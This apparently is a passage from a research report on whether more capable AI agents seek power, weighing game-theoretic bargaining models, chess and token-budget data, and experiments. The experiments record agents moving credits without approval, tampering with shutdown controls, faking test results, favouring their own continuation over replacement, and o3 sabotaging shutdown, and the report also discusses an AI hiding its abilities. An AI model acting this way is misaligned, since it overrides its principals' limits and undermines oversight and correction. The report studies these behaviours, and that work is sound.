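Thorstad expects training to produce fewer badly mistaken goals as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a good reason to expect fewer crude misunderstandings, but it is weaker evidence about how strongly an AI will weigh a harm it understands. An AI with a real but limited aversion to harming people could behave well as long as the possible gains were small.

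### Bargaining and trade with people

So far the permitted option has been fixed, but people could improve it to avoid a conflict. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

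A stronger AI would demand a larger share, but this alone would not rule out a deal. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, an AI with a 90% chance of winning could expect to get 72% by fighting and people could expect 8%. A deal would preserve the other 20% for them to divide. Finding a deal is harder when war would destroy less. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI could ignore what it would lose by fighting only if it had cheap weapons that devastated people, harmed nothing else, and worked too quickly for people to destroy what the AI wanted.

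Trade gives an AI another reason to stay at peace with people. In a forum discussion of their article, also titled *AI rights for human safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task. It might still pay people to maintain its servers, because its computers are more valuable to it when they are searching for primes. This is comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Salib and Goldstein argue that, under the right conditions, a more capable AI benefits more from such trade, because it gives up more primes for each hour it spends on maintenance.

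But people use resources too. Suppose an hour of human maintenance frees one hour of computing, and the energy that supports the worker for that hour could run a computer for half an hour. The AI then gains half an hour of computing by hiring the worker. If the energy could run a computer for two hours, the AI loses an hour. The result is the same whether an hour of computing finds ten primes or ten million, so productive skill cancels out, as it did in the detour model. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could end if an AI's main constraint were something people need to survive, such as energy. They add that a very powerful AI might remove that constraint, for example by building fusion reactors.

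The AI must also have no other supplier that offers the same thing for less. In Yudkowsky's comparison, nobody can sell Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 if he can buy one elsewhere for less, even if it is worth more than that to him. A critic in the *AI rights for human safety* discussion thinks the same will happen to human labour, because companies will be able to manufacture AI workers like any other product. On this view, people may not keep even a comparative advantage for long.

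*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows the same cancellation in a model where people and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep their help. Trade can leave people better off than before AI only if the share of resources they need is smaller than the share of output the AI would lose without them. The AI's productivity cancels out of this condition, but how much of its output it can produce alone still matters. If people need a tenth of the resources, trade stops protecting them once the AI can produce more than 90% of its full output alone.

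People could also protect themselves by threatening damage, but this protection can weaken as the AI becomes more productive. Suppose an independent AI could produce 1,000 units with all the resources, and people could destroy 200 units' worth in a conflict. The AI would let them keep up to 20% of the resources to avoid a fight. If it became able to produce 10,000 units and people could still destroy only 200, it would let them keep no more than 2%. They might accept this peacefully and still be worse off than before AI existed.

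An AI that neither needs nor fears people might still leave them resources because it cares about them. We can calculate how much it has to care from Mohseni's formula for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. Suppose the AI's productivity is 10 and people are ten times as productive as before AI. The AI then has to put at least 73% of its weight on their welfare and the rest on its own goal. If its productivity rises to 1,000 and theirs stays the same, it has to put at least 99.6% on their welfare. If theirs rises a hundredfold too, 73% is still enough, because they then need only a hundredth as many resources. The exact percentages depend on the units, but the example shows another way in which an open-ended goal can outweigh an AI's concern for people.

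### Promises and first strikes

A deal also has to last. One critic in the *AI rights for human safety* discussion expects a misaligned AI to respect human property only until it can safely take over. Mohseni treats this as a commitment problem. An AI that will be much stronger next year can't credibly promise to keep this year's terms, so people may choose to halt its development now, even if both sides would gain from a binding promise. A capable AI that expects this has an incentive to hide its abilities, whether or not its goals are aligned with ours.

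Fear of the other side can lead to conflict even when both prefer peace. In Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AIs under current law, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AIs own property and make contracts would make peace valuable enough to change this.

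For example, if trade raised the value of peace to 6,000 for each side, an AI would do best to hold back as long as it thought people were more than 50% likely to hold back too. Mutual attack would still be a possible outcome, because neither side would want to be the only one to hold back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. According to the paper, an AI's incentive to fight could grow if it expected an attack soon.

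Greater relative strength could make the AI either more or less trusting. If it became better at attacking, so that a surprise attack was worth 5,900, it would keep the peace only if it was at least 91% confident that people would too. If it became better at surviving an attack, so that it would keep 900 instead of nothing, it would need to be only 9% confident. An AI that can defend itself has less reason to strike first, though it may also have less need to compromise.

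### Rivals of similar strength

If progress strengthens every AI equally, it improves their chances against people but not against one another. In his comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett expects other AIs to resist any takeover that would hinder their goals, even if they don't care about people. He sees no strong reason for all AIs to unite, and expects any future war of conquest to have AIs and people on both sides.

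An AI could instead invite its rivals to join it, but Carlsmith points out in the same essay that it would probably have to share the gains with them. In the main example, success was worth 100 and the permitted option 90. If the AI's goal is open-ended and it values every resource equally, an equal split with one partner is worth only 50, so it would choose the permitted option even if victory were certain. If its goal is satiable and half the world's resources are worth 99 to it, it loses only 1 by sharing. A satiable goal can therefore make an AI easier for other AIs to recruit, as well as easier for people to satisfy.

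Copies of the same model might not need to divide anything, because they could all want the same outcome. But Carlsmith warns that each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would. He also points out that people could lose control if several powerful systems separately stopped following instructions, even if no single AI could have defeated the others. Each system would only have to decide whether its own independence was worth the risk, which could be a much easier choice than whether to try to conquer the world.

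## How much extra resources help stronger and weaker players and models

These comparisons used invented gains and chances of success. Some real figures come from chess and tests of language models, where people have given the same extra resource to players or models of very different skill and recorded how much it helped.

### What a knight is worth

A chess rating predicts how well a player will score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should get about 76% of the available points, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. A stronger player can even up a game by giving odds, which means starting without one of their pieces. The rating gap at which such a game becomes even measures how much the missing piece is worth.

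In 2008, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also helped write chess engines (programs that play chess), published rough estimates of how many rating points a knight is worth, drawing on many games against his students. The last column of the table converts these estimates into the score that a player with an extra knight should get against an equal opponent, if the knight helps as much as a rating advantage of that size.

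| Player who gives up a knight | Opponent who makes the game even | Worth of the knight | Score with an extra knight against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points | 97% |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points | 91% |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points | 85% |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points | 76% |

Kaufman thought a knight might be worth 50 rating points between average eight-year-olds, which would raise a player's expected score from 50% to only 57%. He put it at about 1,000 points if the player receiving the knight is an international master, the title below grandmaster. The expected score from a given advantage on the board depends on the players' ratings, according to notes from the University at Buffalo.

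This is because weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an early advantage of one knight rarely lasts. Strong players keep the extra knight and know how to win with it. The knight and the skill to use it are therefore complements.

But both players are better in each row of the table than in the row below, and the result is very different if only one of them improves. A player rated 2400 should already score 97% against one rated 1800 when both have all their pieces, so an extra knight could add at most 3 percentage points. If the weaker player has the extra knight instead, their expected score rises from 3% to 50%. The knight therefore adds at least 15 times as much to the weaker player's expected score.

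Relative strength may affect other contests in a similar way. If an AI system and its rivals all become more skilled, an advantage in resources could matter more, because none of them would waste it. But a system that is far ahead of its rivals may win with or without the advantage.

Kaufman's estimates measure how much a knight helps, not what a player would do to get one. A knight helps a master facing an equal far more than it helps a child, but masters don't cheat to gain one.

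### Winning without a rook

Chess engines now give odds to grandmasters, but they took a long time to become strong enough. In 2008 the leading engine, Rybka, started four games without a knight against John Meyer, whose title was two ranks below grandmaster, and lost them all. The engine Komodo lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon at the same odds in 2020, and an early version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024.

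Leela's developers then trained a neural network for games with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the new version played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2. Against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, Leela won 6 games, drew 7 and lost 1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The handicap was still one knight, so better play had made up for it. The opponents and time limits differed, so the scores don't show exactly how much the engine improved.

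A larger handicap still narrows the stronger player's lead. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman describes two blitz matches (a few minutes per player) between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. Leela won 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more, but an upgrade to the engine's hardware may have reduced the handicap's effect.

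In November 2025, 19 strong players in Israel faced Leela in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of the 31 games Leela played without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Having the rook could therefore have added at most 29 percentage points. A person rated 2166 would normally score about 50% against the same opponents and very little without a rook, so the rook would add nearly 50 points to their score.

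Leela could do this because it kept positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes. Nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as judged by another engine. No amount of skill would make up for a missing rook against an opponent who played perfectly.

Extra thinking time helps people make fewer of these mistakes. At blitz speed, Leela without a rook had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In slow games, Kaufman expects Leela without a rook to be only about level with an international master rated 2400. He expects Leela without a knight to be level with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Joel Benjamin won his slow match against Leela at knight odds, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

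Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a still larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela overall in 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed. After Kaufman allowed slightly more time, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, eventually won by 20 points to 14.

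These matches show that superior skill can make up for a missing resource, but not whether a more skilled agent would want the resource less. Leela didn't choose the handicap. An agent that cared only about winning would still take the rook back if it could, because it would win more often.

### Larger budgets for newer models

Researchers can vary a language model's resources more easily than a chess player's. They set a limit on its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and measure how many more tasks it solves when they raise the limit. More tokens let a model think for longer, try other approaches and check its work.

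The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. They gave hacking tasks to models released in November 2025 and to earlier models, with 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Both groups solved more tasks with the larger budgets, but the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens.

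AISI found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes 25 million, so each extra token helps less than the one before.

A steeper slope makes a larger budget worthwhile. Suppose a solved task is worth $100 to a user and each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling is then worth $5, and the user should stop when the next one would cost more than that. If a newer model gains 10 points per doubling, the limit rises to $10. At the same token price, the user should then buy about twice as many tokens.

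McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured these slopes for several generations of models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and reused AISI's results for ten models on a set of hacking puzzles. The limit was 50 million tokens per attempt on the puzzles and between 5 and 30 million on the other benchmarks. The slope is the average rise in success for each tenfold increase in tokens, from where a model first solves more than 5% of tasks to where its progress levels off.

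The middle column of the table shows how often the newer model had the steeper slope across all 15 pairs of the six models. If age made no difference, this would happen in about seven or eight pairs. The last column, calculated from the study's regressions, compares how many tokens the newest and oldest models wrote to solve tasks that every model could solve.

| Benchmark | Pairs in which the newer model had the steeper slope | Tokens written by the newest model, compared with the oldest |
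|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | Nearly all | 60% fewer |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer's command line) | 12 of 15 | 39% fewer |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 of 15 | Too few shared tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 9 of 15 | 22% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8 of 15 | No clear difference |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 7 of 15 | 37% fewer |

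Newer models usually gained more from a larger budget on the first three benchmarks, but there was little or no trend on the other three. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the test had only 12 problems.

This table supports both sides of the argument about capability. The newest models used fewer tokens than the oldest to solve the same hacking puzzles, but they gained more from each increase in the token budget. This is possible because they could use the extra tokens on harder puzzles that the older models could hardly ever solve. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks.

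Extra tokens probably help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing whether an attack succeeds. On HealthBench, where models can't check their work, every model stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added only about 0.3 points on average.

Models can also become so good at a task that they gain less from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens for AISI's hacking exercise *The Last Ones*, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The oldest and newest models both levelled off before the limit, probably because the oldest couldn't get any further and the newest had already completed most of the steps. In the model of all-or-nothing goals, too, extra resources were worth most at intermediate levels of skill.

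Newer models also tended to gain less from submitting another answer on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they were right the first time more often and had fewer mistakes to correct. Greater skill can therefore make a second chance less valuable even though it makes a long budget more valuable.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gains by estimating the longest hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. One recent model could manage tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

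The absolute gain is much larger at the frontier (12 hours, compared with a little over 3), but the proportional gains are much closer (sevenfold and sixfold). As in the detour model, it matters whether extra tokens cost a fixed sum or a share of what the model could otherwise produce. However, AISI's estimates rose about 60% faster over the past year with the larger budget than with the smaller one, so the proportional gain seems to be growing.

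These results may not apply to all kinds of work. AISI notes that tests by METR, which also evaluates AI systems, suggest that gains from very large budgets may not continue for some software engineering tasks. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates for AI research also show how much the answer can depend on how one measures computing.

In all these tests, the researchers chose the budget, and the models had no opportunity to get more. McFadyen and colleagues prompted the models to keep revising their answers, but the test stopped automatically when a model repeated an answer, and many attempts ended early this way. When nobody told the models whether they were right, 94% of attempts at FrontierMath problems ended in repetition and only 6% used the whole budget. A model can therefore have millions of tokens available and no productive use for them. Because the stop was automatic, these results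 don't show that the models would have turned down a larger budget.

### A year in business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of what models can do with money, in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Every model starts with the same amount of cash and has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

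Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs, which built the Vending-Bench test, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had performed worse than its predecessors. The later Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so even the best models had plenty of room to improve.

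The profits measure productive skill, because each model started with the same cash. They don't measure how much another $1,000 would have helped. To find that out, Andon Labs would have to run each model again with more money and compare the results. The extra cash might make little difference to a model that already had enough to keep its machine full, whether it managed well or badly.

A high profit is also weak evidence that a model wants money, because the test tells it to make as much as it can. It can be equally hard to interpret a low profit. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but also behaved better, so it may have been a worse manager or may have turned down profitable options that the others accepted.

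### The falling price of the same result

As models improve, cheap models can match results that once required expensive ones. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching scores set by leading models fell on six benchmarks. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. For other scores, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they might not last.

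If prices fell 40-fold each year, a job that cost $1,000 would cost $25 a year later and about 63 cents after two years. An agent whose only goal was to finish that job would soon need almost no money for computing.

Prices exaggerate how much of this is due to skill, because a company can also charge less if it has cheaper chips or accepts a smaller profit. The number of tokens a model needs is a better measure of skill, though an imperfect one, because one model may need more computing than another to produce each token. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, token use fell much more slowly than price. On shared tasks where there was a clear difference, the newest models used between 22% and 60% fewer tokens than models about a year older.

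Token prices have fallen fastest for the cheapest models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. The price halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Prices for the most advanced models showed no clear trend, partly because models that reason at length cost about 31.5 times as much, on average, as models that don't.

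Getting last year's performance can therefore cost much less, even though always using the best model may cost more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models. On one set of graduate-level science questions, higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress. The cost of running the most capable models has risen roughly exponentially, although the price per token has generally fallen.

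People disagree about how long these high costs will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if models solve harder problems mainly by thinking for longer, users will have to pay for that thinking every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost may be high at first, but the price of any given level of ability soon falls. Both could be right if users keep moving on to harder problems, because each problem would become cheap to solve while the newest ones would always be expensive.

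None of this shows whether a model would stop once it had finished its work.

### Why total use can rise

When something takes fewer resources to produce, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a company uses 100 hours of computing to write 1,000 reports, and a better model then halves the computing needed for each report. The same 1,000 reports would take 50 hours, but because each one now costs less, the company orders 1,500, which takes 75 hours. It has lost half of the expected saving, so the rebound is 50%.

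If the company ordered 2,500 reports, it would use 125 hours, more than it did before the improvement. Jevons observed this with coal. Total use rises if the number of reports grows by a larger factor than the computing needed for each one shrinks, which here means the number must more than double. If the company wanted only 1,000 reports at any price, there would be no rebound, and total use would fall by half.

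Token budgets on FrontierMath are a small example of growing demand. Epoch AI allowed models 100,000 tokens per problem in spring 2025 and 1 million by November, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million in 2026. The budget grew a hundredfold in a little over a year. At the rate Du found, the price of the cheapest models' tokens roughly halved over the same period, so a model that used its whole budget would cost about 50 times as much per problem.

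Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the share of problems solved by about 12 percentage points on average. Older models had often stopped improving early, so a larger budget would have been mostly wasted on them. Testing with the higher limit became more worthwhile as models grew more capable, and cheaper tokens made it more affordable.

The same two causes operate in the wider market, where total use of computing for AI has risen even as the price of a given result has fallen. Part of the rise comes not from the rebound effect but from new customers and from work that no earlier model could do at any price. For example, if a company starts using an AI agent to find security flaws because agents have only just become good at it, its demand would have risen even if prices had stayed the same.

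As with the company that sells translations, this demand comes from people and companies. It isn't evidence about the models' own goals, because the statistics on prices and total use would be the same whether the models had open-ended goals, satiable ones or no lasting goals.

The distinction is harder to draw when an agent buys computing power on a user's behalf. If the user tells it to earn as much as possible, it may rent more machines because each one brings in more than it costs. This would show that the agent recognized that more machines would help and acted on it, but the open-ended goal would have come from the user. Learning about the agent's propensity would require testing whether it also acquired machines when nobody had asked it to, or when the task didn't require them.

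## Experiments on when AI agents take power or resources

Researchers have begun to test this by giving AI agents ordinary-looking tasks, along with an opportunity to take access, money or running time that nobody has given them. The results bear on whether agents take such things more often when they have more to gain (a larger instrumental margin) and, separately, on whether more capable models do it more often. The first question is easier to test because a researcher can make a shortcut more useful while keeping everything else the same, whereas a more capable model has usually also had different training.

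### A job with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents seven office jobs to do by typing commands. Each job had an official route and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of money for its cloud services. The agent can scale the services down or request a budget extension, but a tool on the machine also lets it move credits from another team, though such transfers require the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to use a more privileged account or tamper with the controls that are about to shut down a machine.

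Ten models did each job three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the agent had done to the machine, so the scores don't depend on how the agent explained itself. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how this varied. The study gives the counts of 4 and 37, and the other counts were calculated from the differences it reports.

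| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, but with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

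Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. While that route is open, the shortcut at most saves the agent some effort. Once it is blocked, the shortcut is worth as much as the whole task, because the best permitted option is to report failure. The exact size of the effect is specific to these tasks, since blocking a route also changed what an agent had to do to get around the block.

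Agents still didn't take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. When the official route left the cloud team 500 credits short, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A larger margin made agents more likely to break the rules, but it usually wasn't enough to make them do so.

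The two conditions that permitted the shortcut give a cleaner test of the effect of usefulness, because they differ in little else. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. They showed almost no sign of seeking credits or access for their own sake. But taking the shortcut broke no rule, so this comparison provides little evidence of how much usefulness matters when the shortcut is prohibited.

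Higher stakes made no difference, but the official route was open in those runs and nearly always worked. An agent that can finish a job with permission gains no more from the shortcut when the job is vital, so this result isn't good evidence against the idea that agents respond to how much the shortcut would add. A better test would raise the stakes and block the official route at the same time, but the study has no condition that does both.

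The study also had no intermediate cases between a useful shortcut and a useless one. It therefore shows that a large margin matters more than a negligible one, but not how quickly rule-breaking rises as the margin grows.

### How skill changes the need for a shortcut

Skill at the permitted work can remove most of an agent's reason to break the rules. Where the official route was open, agents succeeded by using it in 95.7% of runs. Suppose a finished job is worth 100 to an agent and a rule-breaking shortcut is sure to work. The shortcut then adds an average of 4.3 for an agent that would succeed by the official route 95.7% of the time, compared with 50 for an agent that would succeed half the time.

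The agents' behavior fits this account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases with the help of other language models and confirmed that 83 were shortcuts aimed at finishing the job. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. Agents typically turned to the shortcut after that route had stalled or failed.

However, the jobs were easy for all ten models, so the study can't show whether the more capable models took fewer shortcuts. People also tend to give more capable models harder work, where the official route will again fail more often.

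*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server and gave each a series of ten maintenance tasks of varying difficulty. A language model read the records and flagged any attempt, beyond what the task needed, to gain resources, evade oversight or resist shutdown. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

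Power-seeking was more common when a model struggled. The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of the tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, but in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The relationship held when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, so it wasn't just that some tasks were both difficult and tempting.

This fits the idea that a more skilled model has less need for extra power, since it would finish sooner. But the trend was clear for only two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and a longer attempt also gives a model more chances to do something the judge will flag. Part of Gemini's score seems to reflect confusion. It would finish a task and start the next one in the list before anyone told it to, guessing from the name what the task involved.

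Skill can also help an agent find a forbidden shortcut. A weaker or less persistent agent may need the shortcut more but never find it. The same models sometimes cheated by making the automatic tests pass without doing the work. When GPT-5 Mini couldn't build a piece of database software, it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns and never opened the test files, so it hardly ever cheated, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks.

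### Differences between models

In the study of office jobs, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and no other model exceeded 6.5%. The two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and they took the shortcut more often than the others on all seven jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a leading model from the same period as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a gap this large probably has more to do with training than with capability.

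Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in training. On the study's website, *Instrumental Choices*, the rate is 1.2% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for the more capable models from the same companies. Gemini Pro's rate is also slightly lower than that of the smaller Gemini Flash. The more capable model in each pair had the lower rate, but the difference was only two runs for GPT, two for Claude and one for Gemini. The review also found that both of Sonnet's cases were scoring errors, because Sonnet had followed the official route and declined to tamper with anything.

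A small follow-up suggests that Gemini Pro, the stronger model, was easier to restrain than Gemini Flash. On the three jobs with the most shortcuts, again with the official route blocked, the two models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles and not break the rules cut this to 4 of 18. Gemini Pro went from seven of nine runs to none, while Gemini Flash went from six of nine to four.

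Giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well overall, and 14 of the 18 runs then ended with an accepted report. The shortcut was still just as useful for the original job, but the best permitted option was now better because reporting the obstacle counted as completing the work.

### Judging one's own replacement

In a different kind of experiment, researchers ask a model whether to replace an AI system that is supposedly the model itself. In the simple model of replacement, an agent gained little by staying in place if its successor would do the same work better. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge such cases consistently.

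Researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a new system scores up to five percentage points higher than the current one on a handful of tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the new one. The self-preservation rate counts only the scenarios in which a model favours keeping the current system when it plays that system and replacing it when it plays the new one. This excludes cases where the model gives the same verdict in both roles, such as keeping the current system because switching is troublesome, or replacing it out of ambition.

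The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. When they played the current system, models often brought up switching costs or risks that the scenario didn't mention, but dismissed those same costs when they played the newcomer.

The bias shrank as the new system's lead grew, and some models nearly always accepted a replacement that was clearly better. The new system's lead measures what users lose if the old system stays, so the experiment shows that self-preservation becomes less common when users would lose more from it. The scenarios don't define what the old system gains by staying, so the experiment leaves open whether a larger gain would make self-preservation more common.

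When the newcomer's lead was small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the only model shown in detail, also usually preferred to keep the current system when acting as a neutral judge. Some of the inconsistency in those close cases may therefore come from the newcomer overselling itself. When the lead was larger, the neutral judge sided with the newcomer. For the most biased models, Migliarini and colleagues trace the inconsistency mainly to the current system's refusal to be replaced.

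The self-preservation rate had no clear link to capability, measured by scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the 23 models, the correlation was about −0.2, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a version of Grok 4 Fast all scored between 83% and 86% on GPQA, but their self-preservation rates were 3.5%, 20.3% and 77.7%.

More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. This is one of the few comparisons in which a model becomes more capable without retraining, and here greater capability made self-preservation rarer. Extra reasoning may help a model compare the scores properly, or it may help the model work out what the test is for. When the researchers told one reasoning model that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, although its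 results varied a good deal between runs. The rate did not fall for a related model that doesn't reason at length.

A low rate doesn't always show good judgment either. In tests that used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. An agent that expected its successor to share its goals would make a similar distinction, but a model might also favour its own product line because its training data or its developer taught it to.

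The researchers also assigned the roles, so a model may just have argued for the side it was given. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3% in this test, but power-seeking appeared in only about 1.5% of its tasks on the simulated server. Defending a role in conversation and interfering with a machine may be largely separate tendencies.

### Resisting shutdown or misreading instructions

The best-known evidence of self-preservation comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, and sometimes did so even when it was instructed to allow it.

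Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the model immediately asked for the next problem in 1,000 runs per version, except for the last row, which shows how often it complied with the shutdown.

| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
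| Allow the shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

In many of the runs outside the 7%, Gemini tried to hand in its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the clearest instructions, o3 and the related model o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been given conflicting orders and it wasn't clear which took priority, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

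A commenter on the post objected that the resistance was still instrumental convergence. On this view, the models recognise that a shutdown would stop them from finishing and give this some weight, but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, from a general form, in which training has given the model a lasting preference for staying on. The researcher thought that the narrow form and a willingness to follow instructions explained everything they had seen.

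In this report's terms, an unfinished task gives the model a positive instrumental margin on staying on, and finishing the task removes it. A clear order to put shutdown first leaves the instrumental margin unchanged but makes the net margin negative. One would expect all of this from an agent that cares about its assigned task and about obeying people. The commenter and the researcher disagree less about this experiment than about what will happen next. The commenter expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning that favours staying on. The researcher is less worried, as long as developers can set a model's goals and limits by stating them.

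Clear instructions may not always be enough to prevent resistance to shutdown. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and when DeepMind tested them, they worked less well than DeepMind's. Many models may also not have believed the shutdown threat. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was told to allow the shutdown and didn't, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game assumes this is another clue.

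Azarm and colleagues sent models a security alert with the correct code and told them to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60% to 70%, mostly because it suspected the code was stolen. A system administrator should be wary of forged orders, so these refusals are weak evidence that the models wanted to keep running.

A threat of termination gave Opus some reason to protect itself. When told in its instructions that it would lose its job if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, Opus often went back to repair earlier failures and openly said why. This way of staying in operation was close to what its owner wanted anyway.

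### Newer and more capable models

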